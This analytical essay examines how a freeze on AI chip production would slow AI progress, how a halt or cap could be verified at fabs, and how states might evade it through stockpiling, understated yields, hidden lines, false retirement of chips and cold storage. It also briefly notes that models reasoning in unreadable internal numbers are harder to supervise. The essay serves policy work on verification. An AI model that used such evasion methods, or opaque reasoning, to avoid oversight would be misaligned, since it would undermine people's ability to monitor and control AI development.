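The developer also estimated by hand how much growing computing power contributes to the growth in research effort. Computing power for experiments was growing about threefold a year and the number of researchers about twofold, and both growth rates would slow by 2030. From surveys and interviews, the team assumed that ten times as much computing power produces only about 2.5 times as much research progress. It also assumed that extra programmers help even less. On these assumptions, growing computing power accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort.

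Stopping that growth would slow software progress only gradually, since researchers would keep the chips they had. The pace would fall toward 30 percent of what it would otherwise have been, averaging about half over the first 12 years. Training runs would also stop growing, which would roughly double the delay. Together these effects would make progress about four times slower. A halt in 2029 would achieve much less because the automated coder would be only about a year away, too soon for the missing chips to matter much.

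The model holds computing power constant after the halt, but letting chips wear out would slow research only a little more. Under the same assumption about experiments, a stock that lost 9 percent a year for five years would support 17 percent less research effort than at the start.

### How much slower software would make breakout

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use an even simpler model, in which computing power for experiments is the only input to software research and ideas may get harder to find. Solving their equation for a fixed number of chips gives software efficiency after t years, compared with the start of the freeze:

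(1 + a × g × t)^(1/b)

In this formula, g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor of experimental computing before the freeze, a measures how strongly research responds to that computing, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures developer's figures put g at 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) and a at 0.4. If software had been improving threefold a year, b must also be about 0.4.

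With those values, software efficiency would improve about 18-fold in five years, instead of 243-fold at the old pace. If the chips used for experiments also wore out at 9 percent a year, the improvement would be about 16-fold. The training run in the example would then take about three days, down from 29 at the start of the freeze. Effective compute would keep rising for about 16 years, until losses from chips wearing out exceeded the gains from software.

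This calculation probably overstates the freeze's effect, because it leaves out the contribution of researchers, whether human or AI. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without more chips. They tested how training compute affects the length of task a model can complete, using two families of models trained with different amounts of computing, and the results fit their theory reasonably well. The test didn't cover how much research depends on experiments.

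Companies could also move chips from running finished models to research and training. If running models takes about 85 percent of AI computing, moving half of those chips would nearly quadruple the computing power for research and training, enough to offset about 14 years of attrition at 9 percent a year. The companies would lose a lot of revenue, but a government preparing to break out might not care.

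A freeze also would not immediately limit the size of training runs. A million H100s are less than 2 percent of the stock expected at the end of 2026, so a state or a large company could still assemble clusters much bigger than that from existing chips.

### The faster progress of late 2026

The forecast of a nine-year delay is out of date. In its first quarterly update of 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On that timeline, a halt at the start of 2027 would come only about 18 months before the automated coder. Interpolating between the model's two runs suggests a delay of roughly two years. This estimate is crude, and a new run could produce a different result, but the benefit of a halt depends on how early it begins.

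Progress has accelerated since that update. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

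Whether AI can replace chips as an input to research matters more for a freeze. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research group Forethought, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a shortage of computing. He takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that experiments limit progress, but still thinks a bottleneck could appear later. The doubling happened while companies were adding chips at a record pace, so it is weak evidence about research with a frozen stock.

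Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence behind this view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret the data.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than over the previous several years. Both larger training runs and better software reduce loss, so this doesn't show that software progress became seven times faster.

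The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, using the chips it had accumulated. If so, part of the jump was a one-time gain. This would also be a warning for a freeze, because a stock of fairly new chips may allow a lot of progress that developers have not yet had time to make.

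Software progress could still be held back if some techniques work only in ever larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small. Davidson argues that companies probably measure the value of a new technique every few months at their current scale, so little of the measured gain comes from later growth in scale. This is a guess about private data, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the figures that would settle it.

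### Whether to pause hardware or software

Plan A, the main scenario of *AI 2040*, pauses software progress and adds chips, the opposite of a production freeze. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China put their chips in data centers that both countries can audit, and they jointly raise a shared limit on AI capability. Companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

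In July 2026 Davidson argued in a post for Forethought that governments should instead start by banning new chips and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software. The strongest reason is that, with fewer chips, AI would improve more slowly if the agreement collapsed. AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times faster. Plan A's hundredfold increase by 2033 could therefore shorten a year-long explosion to two weeks. By the same estimate, if the chip stock shrank 9 percent a year for five years, the year-long explosion would last about 40 percent longer. Plan A would also leave published but forbidden algorithms that a violator could use at once.

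The best argument for Plan A is that hidden projects can benefit from software developed elsewhere, but not from new chips in audited data centers. A researcher can carry a better training method out in their head, which makes every hidden chip more productive. If 1.5 percent of the chips escaped tracking, as Plan A assumes, and software efficiency tripled each year, then after four years those chips would have as much effective compute as the entire stock had at the start. If software progress slowed as much as in the calculation above, this would take a decade or more.

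Forethought concedes the point and suggests ways to reduce the leakage. Companies could improve their security, favor algorithms that work only on large clusters, and design software that runs badly on any chips but their own. None of these measures would help much against a government that was secretly using research from its own companies.

Plan A may also produce AI that people can supervise more easily. Developers with plenty of chips can use very large models that reason in readable text, while those short of chips have more incentive to build smaller models that reason in internal numbers people can't read. Davidson considers this a serious drawback of pausing hardware first and isn't sure which approach is safer, but still prefers pausing hardware first because it is easier to reverse.

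Freezing chip production and letting existing chips wear out would carry out only half of Davidson's plan. The other half is keeping software progress slow, which a ban on making chips would do only indirectly.

### A freeze without limits on research

Some people think the indirect effect could be enough. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* proposed "Plan A*", which would tightly restrict the supply of computing power and let research continue at the resulting slower pace. The commenter thought this could buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. That is much longer than the updated AI Futures forecast suggests for a halt in 2027, though restrictions that took chips away from developers would slow research more than a production freeze.

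Another commenter objected that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, as they have with some military technologies. Kokotajlo replied that such limits might help but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would also be a problem if the American and Chinese governments both knew of such an algorithm, because each could run it without the other noticing.

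Without limits on research, a freeze would become less effective every year even if nobody cheated. Negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit on the size of training runs or unmonitored clusters, because software progress would let the same amount of computing achieve more. That progress would also make the freeze easier to live with, since hospitals and businesses could get better service from fewer chips.

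Another option is to limit the models themselves. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but noted that pretraining loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used freely downloadable models to estimate how much progress pretraining loss misses. Among those with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models. If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

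Limiting the chips used for experiments would slow software research more directly than a production freeze. Under the AI Futures team's assumptions, research effort would fall by about 60 percent if an agreement cut the number of these chips by 90 percent on its first day. Attrition at 9 percent a year would take 24 years to make the same cut. But inspectors would have to distinguish experiments from ordinary use inside working data centers, which is much more intrusive than checking that a factory has stopped.

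## How a halt or cap on chip production could be verified

A complete halt to AI chip production would be fairly easy to verify. Very few companies make the memory and packaging that AI chips need, and AI chips use nearly all of that capacity. A yearly cap would be much harder to verify, since inspectors would have to work inside the plants and count the output. Neither check would reveal how many chips a country had hidden before the agreement began.

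### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. In a fabrication plant, or fab, lithography machines project patterns onto the wafer with ultraviolet light, and other machines etch the patterns and add layers of metal and insulation. The finished wafer holds dozens of large processors, called dies. Memory makers separately stack thin memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts processor dies and HBM side by side on a base with fine wiring, usually with TSMC's CoWoS process. After testing, another company installs the accelerators in servers.

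| Step | Who does it | What outsiders can see | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making lithography machines | ASML alone for EUV; ASML, Nikon and Canon for older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines | Exports of very large machines | Machines, major parts, service visits |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC, for about 90 percent of advanced wafers | Construction, electricity use | Wafers started and finished, designs in production |
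| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | New buildings, company sales | Memory stacks |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | New buildings, electricity use | Dies and memory stacks received, packages finished |
| Testing | Chip makers and contractors | Very little | Chips passed and rejected |
| Server assembly | Many companies, such as Super Micro | Some shipments | Serial numbers, customers |

Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Most of these chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support.

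Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. Governments could therefore close the CoWoS and HBM lines with little effect on other products, but closing the fabs that make the wafers would also cut off processors for new phones and laptops.

If the fabs stayed open, diverting even a small share of wafers could matter. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 400,000 wafers went into AI processors in 2025. The world's stock of AI chips grew by about 15 million H100-equivalents that year, or roughly 37 per wafer. Diverting 1 percent of all advanced wafers could supply processors for about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's expected output in 2026. The violator would still need memory and packaging, so those two steps are the best places to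 look for violations.

Inspectors would also need an inventory of unfinished chips on the first day. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes a processor die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that the chip is packaged about eight weeks before it ships. Anyone who kept dies and HBM out of the inventory could assemble them into finished chips later. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Huawei stockpiled both before export controls took effect.

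### Methods and their readiness

Satellite photographs can show a new fab under construction, and infrared images and electricity records can suggest whether a plant is running, but none of these can show which chips it makes. To find that out, inspectors would have to go inside, where they could compare production records with what they saw on the line, install cameras, interview workers and audit inventories.

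Governments can also track lithography machines, spare parts and materials to find out who could be making chips. Under a chain of custody, each company documents the components it receives, stores and passes on, so that a missing batch can be traced to a particular handover. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that no single method is foolproof and recommends combining several, so that each covers the weaknesses of others.

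Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible many of these methods were and how long they would take to design and put in place. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated technological readiness on a different scale in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a fab has shut down | – | High |
| Finding new or unregistered fabs | High, under 1 year | High |
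| Inspecting working fabs | High, under 1 year | Medium |
| Tracking or controlling equipment and materials | Medium, 1–3 years | Medium |

Scher and Thiergart rate a method "high" if it faces no major technological hurdles, and "medium" if it needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Barnett and colleagues use "medium" for methods that need significant effort to work in the real world. This may explain why Barnett and colleagues rate fab inspections lower, since inspectors need no new technology but do need access, training and agreed procedures.

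These ratings are weak evidence. Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The two sets of ratings also aren't independent, because Scher worked on both.

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement would have a new technical body, run by the coalition, monitor chip production. The body would monitor high-bandwidth memory (HBM), processor fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly, and would track each chip until it was installed in a declared facility. A plant that had stopped because the body could not track its output could restart once the body approved the plant's monitoring. A plant that was being closed or converted would remain under monitoring until the body had overseen the change.

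Any sale of chipmaking equipment between members would need consensus in the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could block a sale. Members would generally not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to nonmembers, and would need authorization to sell them other advanced chips.

A production freeze could use most of these mechanisms, but the draft leaves the hardest details to unwritten annexes, which would define an AI chip and a production facility and specify how to monitor them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to judge from its appearance, yet they also describe AI chips as easy to tell apart from others. Both can be true if an inspector can open the package and test the chip, though someone watching trucks leave the plant would learn much less.

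### Confirming that a plant is idle

The easiest claim to check is that a plant is making nothing. Barnett and colleagues propose a worldwide moratorium on new AI computing hardware, which they say "rival states can independently verify with ease". A closed plant would receive few deliveries and use much less electricity. Inspectors could also seal its machines and return occasionally to check the seals.

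This is convincing for a whole building that has shut down. But an owner who hoped to reopen would probably keep filtering the air and maintaining the machines, so the plant would still draw some power. Observers might confuse a plant on standby with one running a single line.

Partial shutdowns would be harder to confirm from outside. HBM begins as memory dies in plants that also make memory for phones and computers, so a freeze would close the stacking lines and leave the rest of the plant running. Governments could avoid this problem by closing every advanced fab, but about 88 percent of the lost wafers would have been for products other than the main AI chips. A halt could therefore be verified "with ease" only if it closed every advanced fab, at very high cost, or relied on closing dedicated packaging lines.

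### Confirming that a plant makes only other chips

SMIC's fabs show why a working fab needs inspectors. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC uses seven-nanometer-class processes for both Huawei's Kirin phone processor and its Ascend 910B AI chip. Satellite images could not show which chip was in production. An automated track also carries wafers across an enclosed bridge between two SMIC fabs, so an inspector assigned to one building could miss work done in the other.

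Inspectors inside a fab could easily tell AI processors from phone processors. Each chip design needs its own set of photomasks, the stencils that carry the chip's pattern. Inspectors could keep a register of approved masks and compare sample wafers with it. A phone processor is also far smaller than an AI processor and has no connections for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Like AI chips, many gaming chips have large dies and matrix units, which are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. The two differ mainly in memory and interconnect, the links that let chips exchange data. Gaming cards generally use cheaper memory mounted around the processor, and they lack the fast links that allow thousands of AI chips to work on one training run.

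Companies have repeatedly redesigned chips to stay below legal limits on these features. The first American export rules, in 2022, applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with an interconnect of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reduced the A100's interconnect to 400 and sold it in China as the A800. In 2023 the United States dropped the interconnect test and relied mainly on a score called total processing performance:

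score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a license. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's H20 scores about 2,400, and the company lowered the score of its RTX 4090 gaming card from about 5,300 to about 4,700. A million of the modified cards would have as much arithmetic power on paper as 300,000 H100s, although they would be much harder to combine for training. Chinese companies at one point had more than 1.3 million H20s on order, according to the Institute for Progress, and Tencent had installed some in a facility used to train a large model.

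A definition based on HBM would have a similar weakness. Huawei already uses slower, Chinese-made memory in many of its chips, and some companies build chips for running finished models without any HBM.

The best defense against evading limits with slower chips is to count total computing power instead of setting a single performance threshold. If every chip above a low minimum performance counted toward a national total in proportion to its performance, a designer would gain nothing by replacing one fast chip with three slower ones. Chips below the minimum could still add up, so inspectors would have to watch for unusual orders. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that inspectors review designs and test randomly selected chips against them. This could reveal extra matrix units that a company had switched off and planned to reactivate, but companies and governments would worry that inspectors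 might steal designs.

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would also restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. This would make it harder to fit more computing power under the draft's threshold. The restriction would be difficult to verify, though, because engineers design chips on ordinary computers.

### Confirming that a plant stays within its quota

Outsiders struggle to estimate how many chips a plant makes, even when nobody is hiding it. An Institute for Progress estimate quoted by the Hudson Institute puts Huawei's 2026 production at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate. Epoch AI's estimate is 880,000 H100-equivalents, two to six times as many. Different assumptions about Huawei's memory supply may explain some of the gap, but a quota would be of little use if the other side's count could be wrong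 by that much.

Inspectors would do better by balancing what goes into a plant against what comes out:

dies started = good chips + rejected dies + dies still in production

The easiest way to cheat is to understate the yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 wafers with 60 large dies each, and 70 percent of the dies work, giving 42,000 good dies and 18,000 rejects. If the plant reports a yield of 60 percent, it can hide 6,000 good dies, but then it must account for 24,000 rejects when it has only 18,000.

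Inspectors could therefore collect all the rejects and test a sample before destroying them. If the plant filled the gap with 6,000 fakes, a quarter of the rejects would be fake, and a random sample of 20 would have a 99.7 percent chance of including at least one. If only one reject in 100 were fake, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding one. They would also need to recognize a fake, which might require the plant's own test data.

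Inspectors could also compare records from different companies. Each Nvidia B200 contains two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a packaging plant with a quota of 100,000 B200s should use 200,000 dies and 800,000 stacks. If the plant cheated, a fab and a memory maker would have to falsify their records to match.

This check is stronger when the companies answer to different governments. The Chinese government could coordinate false records at SMIC and at Chinese memory and packaging companies. China might not trust records from Taiwan and South Korea, which depend on the United States for their defense. Each side would probably want its own inspectors in the other's plants.

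Governments could also make a low quota easier to check by closing most of the production lines. In 2025, a CoWoS wafer carried about 28 H100-equivalents on average. At that rate, a quota of 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year, or 3 percent of the expected stock at the end of 2026, would need about 5,000 wafers a month. TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 a month by the end of 2025. Governments could close about 93 percent of that capacity and concentrate inspectors on the rest, although the closed lines could be restarted.

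An accurate count at the factory would not show where the chips went. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC by ordering through other Chinese companies. TSMC could have counted those wafers correctly and still misidentified the customer.

Checks at the destination can fail too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that inspectors make scheduled or unannounced visits to data centers and compare serial numbers with those that companies have reported. To show how people can fake an inspection, it cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. Scher and Thiergart note that basic serial numbers offer little protection against a determined government. They expect sufficiently secure identifiers to take one to three years to develop.

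### Whether a country could build a secret fab

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret fab cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex to build unnoticed. They expect this to remain true for several years. If dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, a fab small and simple enough to build in secret could be sufficient. Even then, they think the fab would be easier to find than a data center with enough chips for dangerous AI.

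China's experience weakens the part of this argument that depends on EUV machines. ASML told Reuters, in an article reposted on the forum SemiWiki, that it had never sold one to a customer in China. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes AI chips with older DUV machines, using multipatterning, which exposes the same layer several times to produce finer lines than a single exposure could. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

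Inspectors would therefore have to track DUV machines as well, which many ordinary fabs use. The equipment is already hard to control. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* describes Chinese fabs improving an older ASML model, the Twinscan NXT:1980i, with secondhand lenses, sensors and wafer stages. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that gaps in verification and in the rules on servicing allowed Chinese fabs to maintain restricted machines. China has also begun mass-producing its own DUV tools, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, so records of foreign sales will cover a shrinking share of its equipment.

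Even one missing lithography machine could matter. A machine in the NXT:1980 series can make about 275 wafer exposures an hour, or nearly 200,000 a month if it runs without interruption. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, a small plant processing 1,000 wafers a month would use only a fifth of that capacity. The plant would also need many other machines, a clean room, pure chemicals, memory and packaging, and hiding all of this would be much harder than hiding the lithography machine alone.

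The plant's output would be small by today's standards. Suppose each wafer holds 80 large dies, 12 percent of them work, and each working chip is a third as fast as an H100. The plant would make about 38,000 H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, it would take 26 years to match the million H100s in the earlier breakout example. With a 50 percent yield, it would take about six years.

Software progress could change this conclusion within several years. If software efficiency improved 18-fold, as it might during five years of a freeze, about 56,000 H100s could do the same training run in the same time. The low-yield plant could make that many in about a year and a half. If software instead kept improving threefold a year, 4,100 H100s would be enough after five years, and the plant could make them in about six weeks.

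Scher and Thiergart suggest watching the hundreds to thousands of experts who can design or fabricate advanced chips or build frontier AI, since a secret project would need some of them. They also warn that highly capable AI could help a violator find other ways to make chips. Advances in fabrication could also make small plants more productive, and Article VIII would restrict research on such advances.

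A hidden production line inside a declared fab is a more immediate danger than a secret fab. The declared fab would already have the machines, staff and chemicals, and its construction and power use would look normal. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address this risk because they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Of the eight proposals they reviewed, six would track chip production but only three include fab inspections.

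### Whether fabs are easier to check than data centers

A complete halt to chip production would probably be easier to verify than rules on data center computations. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, while a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. Inspectors at a chip plant look for physical objects, whereas inspectors at a data center may have to determine what a computation is for without seeing secret data or code. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

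The advantage is smaller for a cap, because inspectors would have to protect chip designs, measure yields and follow chips to their destinations. Astral Codex Ten's post on AI Futures Project's Plan A calls control of the chip supply easy. Under that plan, factories would ship only to licensed customers and both countries would send auditors. The post says the United States already has something similar. Smugglers have still brought large numbers of AI chips into China under the existing system.

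The comparison also leaves out existing chips. Perfect records from every fab would show that a country had stopped making chips, but wouldn't account for the ones it already had. Even at a quota of 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year, monitored plants would take more than 30 years to match the computing power the world is expected to have at the end of 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no publicly known owner.

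## How stockpiling and false retirement could defeat a freeze

A state could get around a production freeze by buying chips before it began, storing parts to assemble later, hiding chips, or reporting working chips as dead. China responded to American export controls partly by buying ahead and storing parts on a large scale. False retirement could undermine a freeze even more. A state that reported annual losses of 9 percent when only 4 percent of its chips were failing could hide about a fifth of its original stock within five years. Good rules could make most of these methods much harder, but they would do little about chips that a state never declared.

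### Buying ahead

Talks about a freeze would give every party a reason to buy as many chips as it could before the deadline. Even without a rush, if attrition were 9 percent a year, it would take almost ten years to undo one year of growth at the present rate.

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and would normally add 150 in the year before the freeze. If it adds 225 instead, it starts the freeze with 325 units rather than 250, or 30 percent more. Attrition would take nearly three years to bring the total back down to 250 at a loss rate of 9 percent a year, and more than six years at 4 percent.

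Factory capacity limits how much all countries can stockpile at once. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) found that demand for advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging exceeded supply, and that some customers were offering double the usual price. A country could therefore stockpile mainly by outbidding others, which could help a party with fewer chips a great deal. By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. Receiving that many just before a freeze would increase China's expected stock of 5.7 million H100-equivalents by about 35 percent.

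Buyers can act quickly when they expect a restriction. The American plan to restrict HBM sales to China leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024, according to a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The government announced the rule on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in that month.

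China acquired about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in all, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Those chips would provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting any that failed in packaging. For comparison, ChinaTalk estimated all the AI computing power on Chinese territory at 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

CSIS estimated that Huawei obtained more than 2 million processor dies from TSMC through other companies, while Patel and colleagues estimated more than 2.9 million. Each 910C needs two dies, so the higher figure would be enough for about 1.45 million chips, close to the number that the memory could supply.

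Chinese companies stockpiled manufacturing equipment too. *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), written testimony to the US Congress, describes how two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought more machines than their customers' orders required. An industry source called this a "buy everything you can, while you can" strategy. The two companies then sold the machines to SMIC, which expected to reach 50,000 seven-nanometer wafers a month by the end of 2025. They could do this partly because some American rules restricted particular buyers and uses instead of all of China.

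A loophole can give buyers time to stockpile, just as a long warning can. When the first American limits were set in October 2022, officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip just below them. Instead, Nvidia made the A800 by blowing tiny fuses inside finished A100s. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December, but it didn't change the rule until the following October. Nvidia's sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion, though this figure covers all its products.

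Rising sales alone don't prove that buyers are stockpiling. Nvidia's quarterly sales to China grew from $1.6 billion in the spring of 2023 to $4 billion that autumn, as the United States was tightening its export controls. But its worldwide revenue grew by the same factor, so China's share stayed at 22 percent.

To prevent a rush of orders, governments could stop deliveries on the day they announced the talks, or at least leave no gap between an agreement and its enforcement. All supplier countries would have to act together. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American equipment controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies placed rush orders in the meantime. The parties would also need a way to suspend sales of a borderline chip immediately while they argued about it.

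### A backdated baseline

A backdated baseline would make it pointless to rush to buy chips before a freeze. Each party's permitted stock would depend on what it had on a date before the talks became public. A party that had bought more since then would have to surrender the excess or put it in storage that the other parties could inspect.

The main difficulty with backdating the baseline is that stocks also grow without stockpiling. If a stock has grown 2.5-fold in a year, a baseline set one year back would count 60 percent of it as excess, including many chips that hospitals and businesses already relied on. A baseline set three months back would count about 20 percent as excess, and one set a month back about 7 percent.

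Governments could instead allow each party the stock it would have had if it had kept growing at its earlier pace. In the example above, the country that rushed could keep 250 of its 325 units and would have to give up or store the other 75. This version would not affect normal purchases. But it would favor whichever party had been growing faster, so a rival that export controls had kept short of chips would probably object.

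Either version requires good records of the past, because inspectors can't go back and count. Public records aren't accurate enough. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its estimate of the world's AI computing power by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Manufacturers' delivery records would be better, but they don't always identify the final user.

The baseline would also have to include unsold chips. IFP estimated that Nvidia had as many as 950,000 unsold H200s in March 2026. If an agreement counted only chips in data centers, Nvidia could deliver all of these after the freeze began without making any new ones.

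Some unsold stock would be hard to assign to a country. In 2025 Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20 chips, but Beijing then told local companies to stop buying them. The Decoder reported that thousands of finished dies were left unused at Amkor, an American packaging company. Nvidia, which is also American, had ordered the dies for Chinese customers, so negotiators would have to decide which country's total should include them.

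### Storing parts for later

A state that began a freeze with a stockpile of dies and HBM like Huawei's could keep producing chips for a year or more if the agreement banned only the making of new parts. According to TrendForce, CSIS's sources said Huawei believed its stored memory would last for a year of production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 900,000 chips in late 2024 and 2025, drawing heavily on its stockpile, and still had enough at the start of 2026 for another 280,000.

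If a freeze banned only packaging, companies could keep making dies and memory and stockpile them. A state that later left the agreement would then need to do only the last steps of production.

The safest rule would ban every step and require each party to declare its parts on the first day. The parties could then destroy the parts, seal them, or count them as chips. To count them, inspectors would work out how many chips the parts could make:

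possible chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

A party with 2.9 million dies and 8 million memory stacks could make only 1 million Ascend 910Cs, because each chip needs two dies and eight stacks. The remaining 900,000 dies would be useless until the party found more memory. Inspectors would still need to record them, since the party could use smuggled memory to make them into another 450,000 chips.

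Stored parts normally lose value as designs change. Much of Huawei's stored memory is an older type that doesn't fit its newest high-memory chip, the Ascend 950DT, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to use that memory to make more 910Cs. In a freeze, old parts would keep their value, and so would old chips.

Purchases from abroad leave evidence. Epoch AI used unexplained jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors to estimate how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) smugglers brought into China, though it calls the result highly speculative. Analysts who took apart an Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Neither method would help much with a state that made and stored its own parts, so inspectors would need to track output inside the plants.

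The United States has since made it harder to buy dies through other companies. Foundries such as TSMC must now check both the firms that design chips and the firms that package them, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains. A freeze would need similar checks at any fab that kept making other products.

Inspectors should also count memory attached to chips that don't work. According to Patel and colleagues, two companies supplied China with nonfunctional chips carrying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) after the ban took effect. The buyers presumably wanted to remove the memory and use it elsewhere.

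### Chips that nobody has declared

Public records account for most AI chips, but a large stock could still be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses for its totals.

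Most of the chips in the last group are probably not hidden. Epoch AI uses the category "Other" for owners outside China that are not among the largest cloud companies and AI developers, and many of these owners are ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, might remain unaccounted for after a closer search. They use this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

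AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes that governments would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly by following customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, according to Astral Codex Ten. The missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million, less than a third of the error that Epoch AI corrected in April. Governments might reach 98.5 percent because they can demand private records and use their intelligence agencies, but public data can't show whether they would.

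Comparing records from different sources can reveal where chips may be missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). This doesn't prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did. The model's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the chips that smugglers diverted, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent.

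Inspectors can also look for the data centers themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find those using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. One automated system found every data center above that size in a test sample and missed every smaller one. A cluster of 100 H100s can fit in a shipping container. If a state tried to conceal its data centers, outsiders couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

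Cold storage would defeat these methods, because unpowered chips need no cooling and use no electricity. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and warehouse searches. The state would need power and cooling once it used the chips, but it could install them in its original data centers as the chips there failed. After ten years at a 9 percent annual loss rate, about three fifths of those data centers' capacity would be free.

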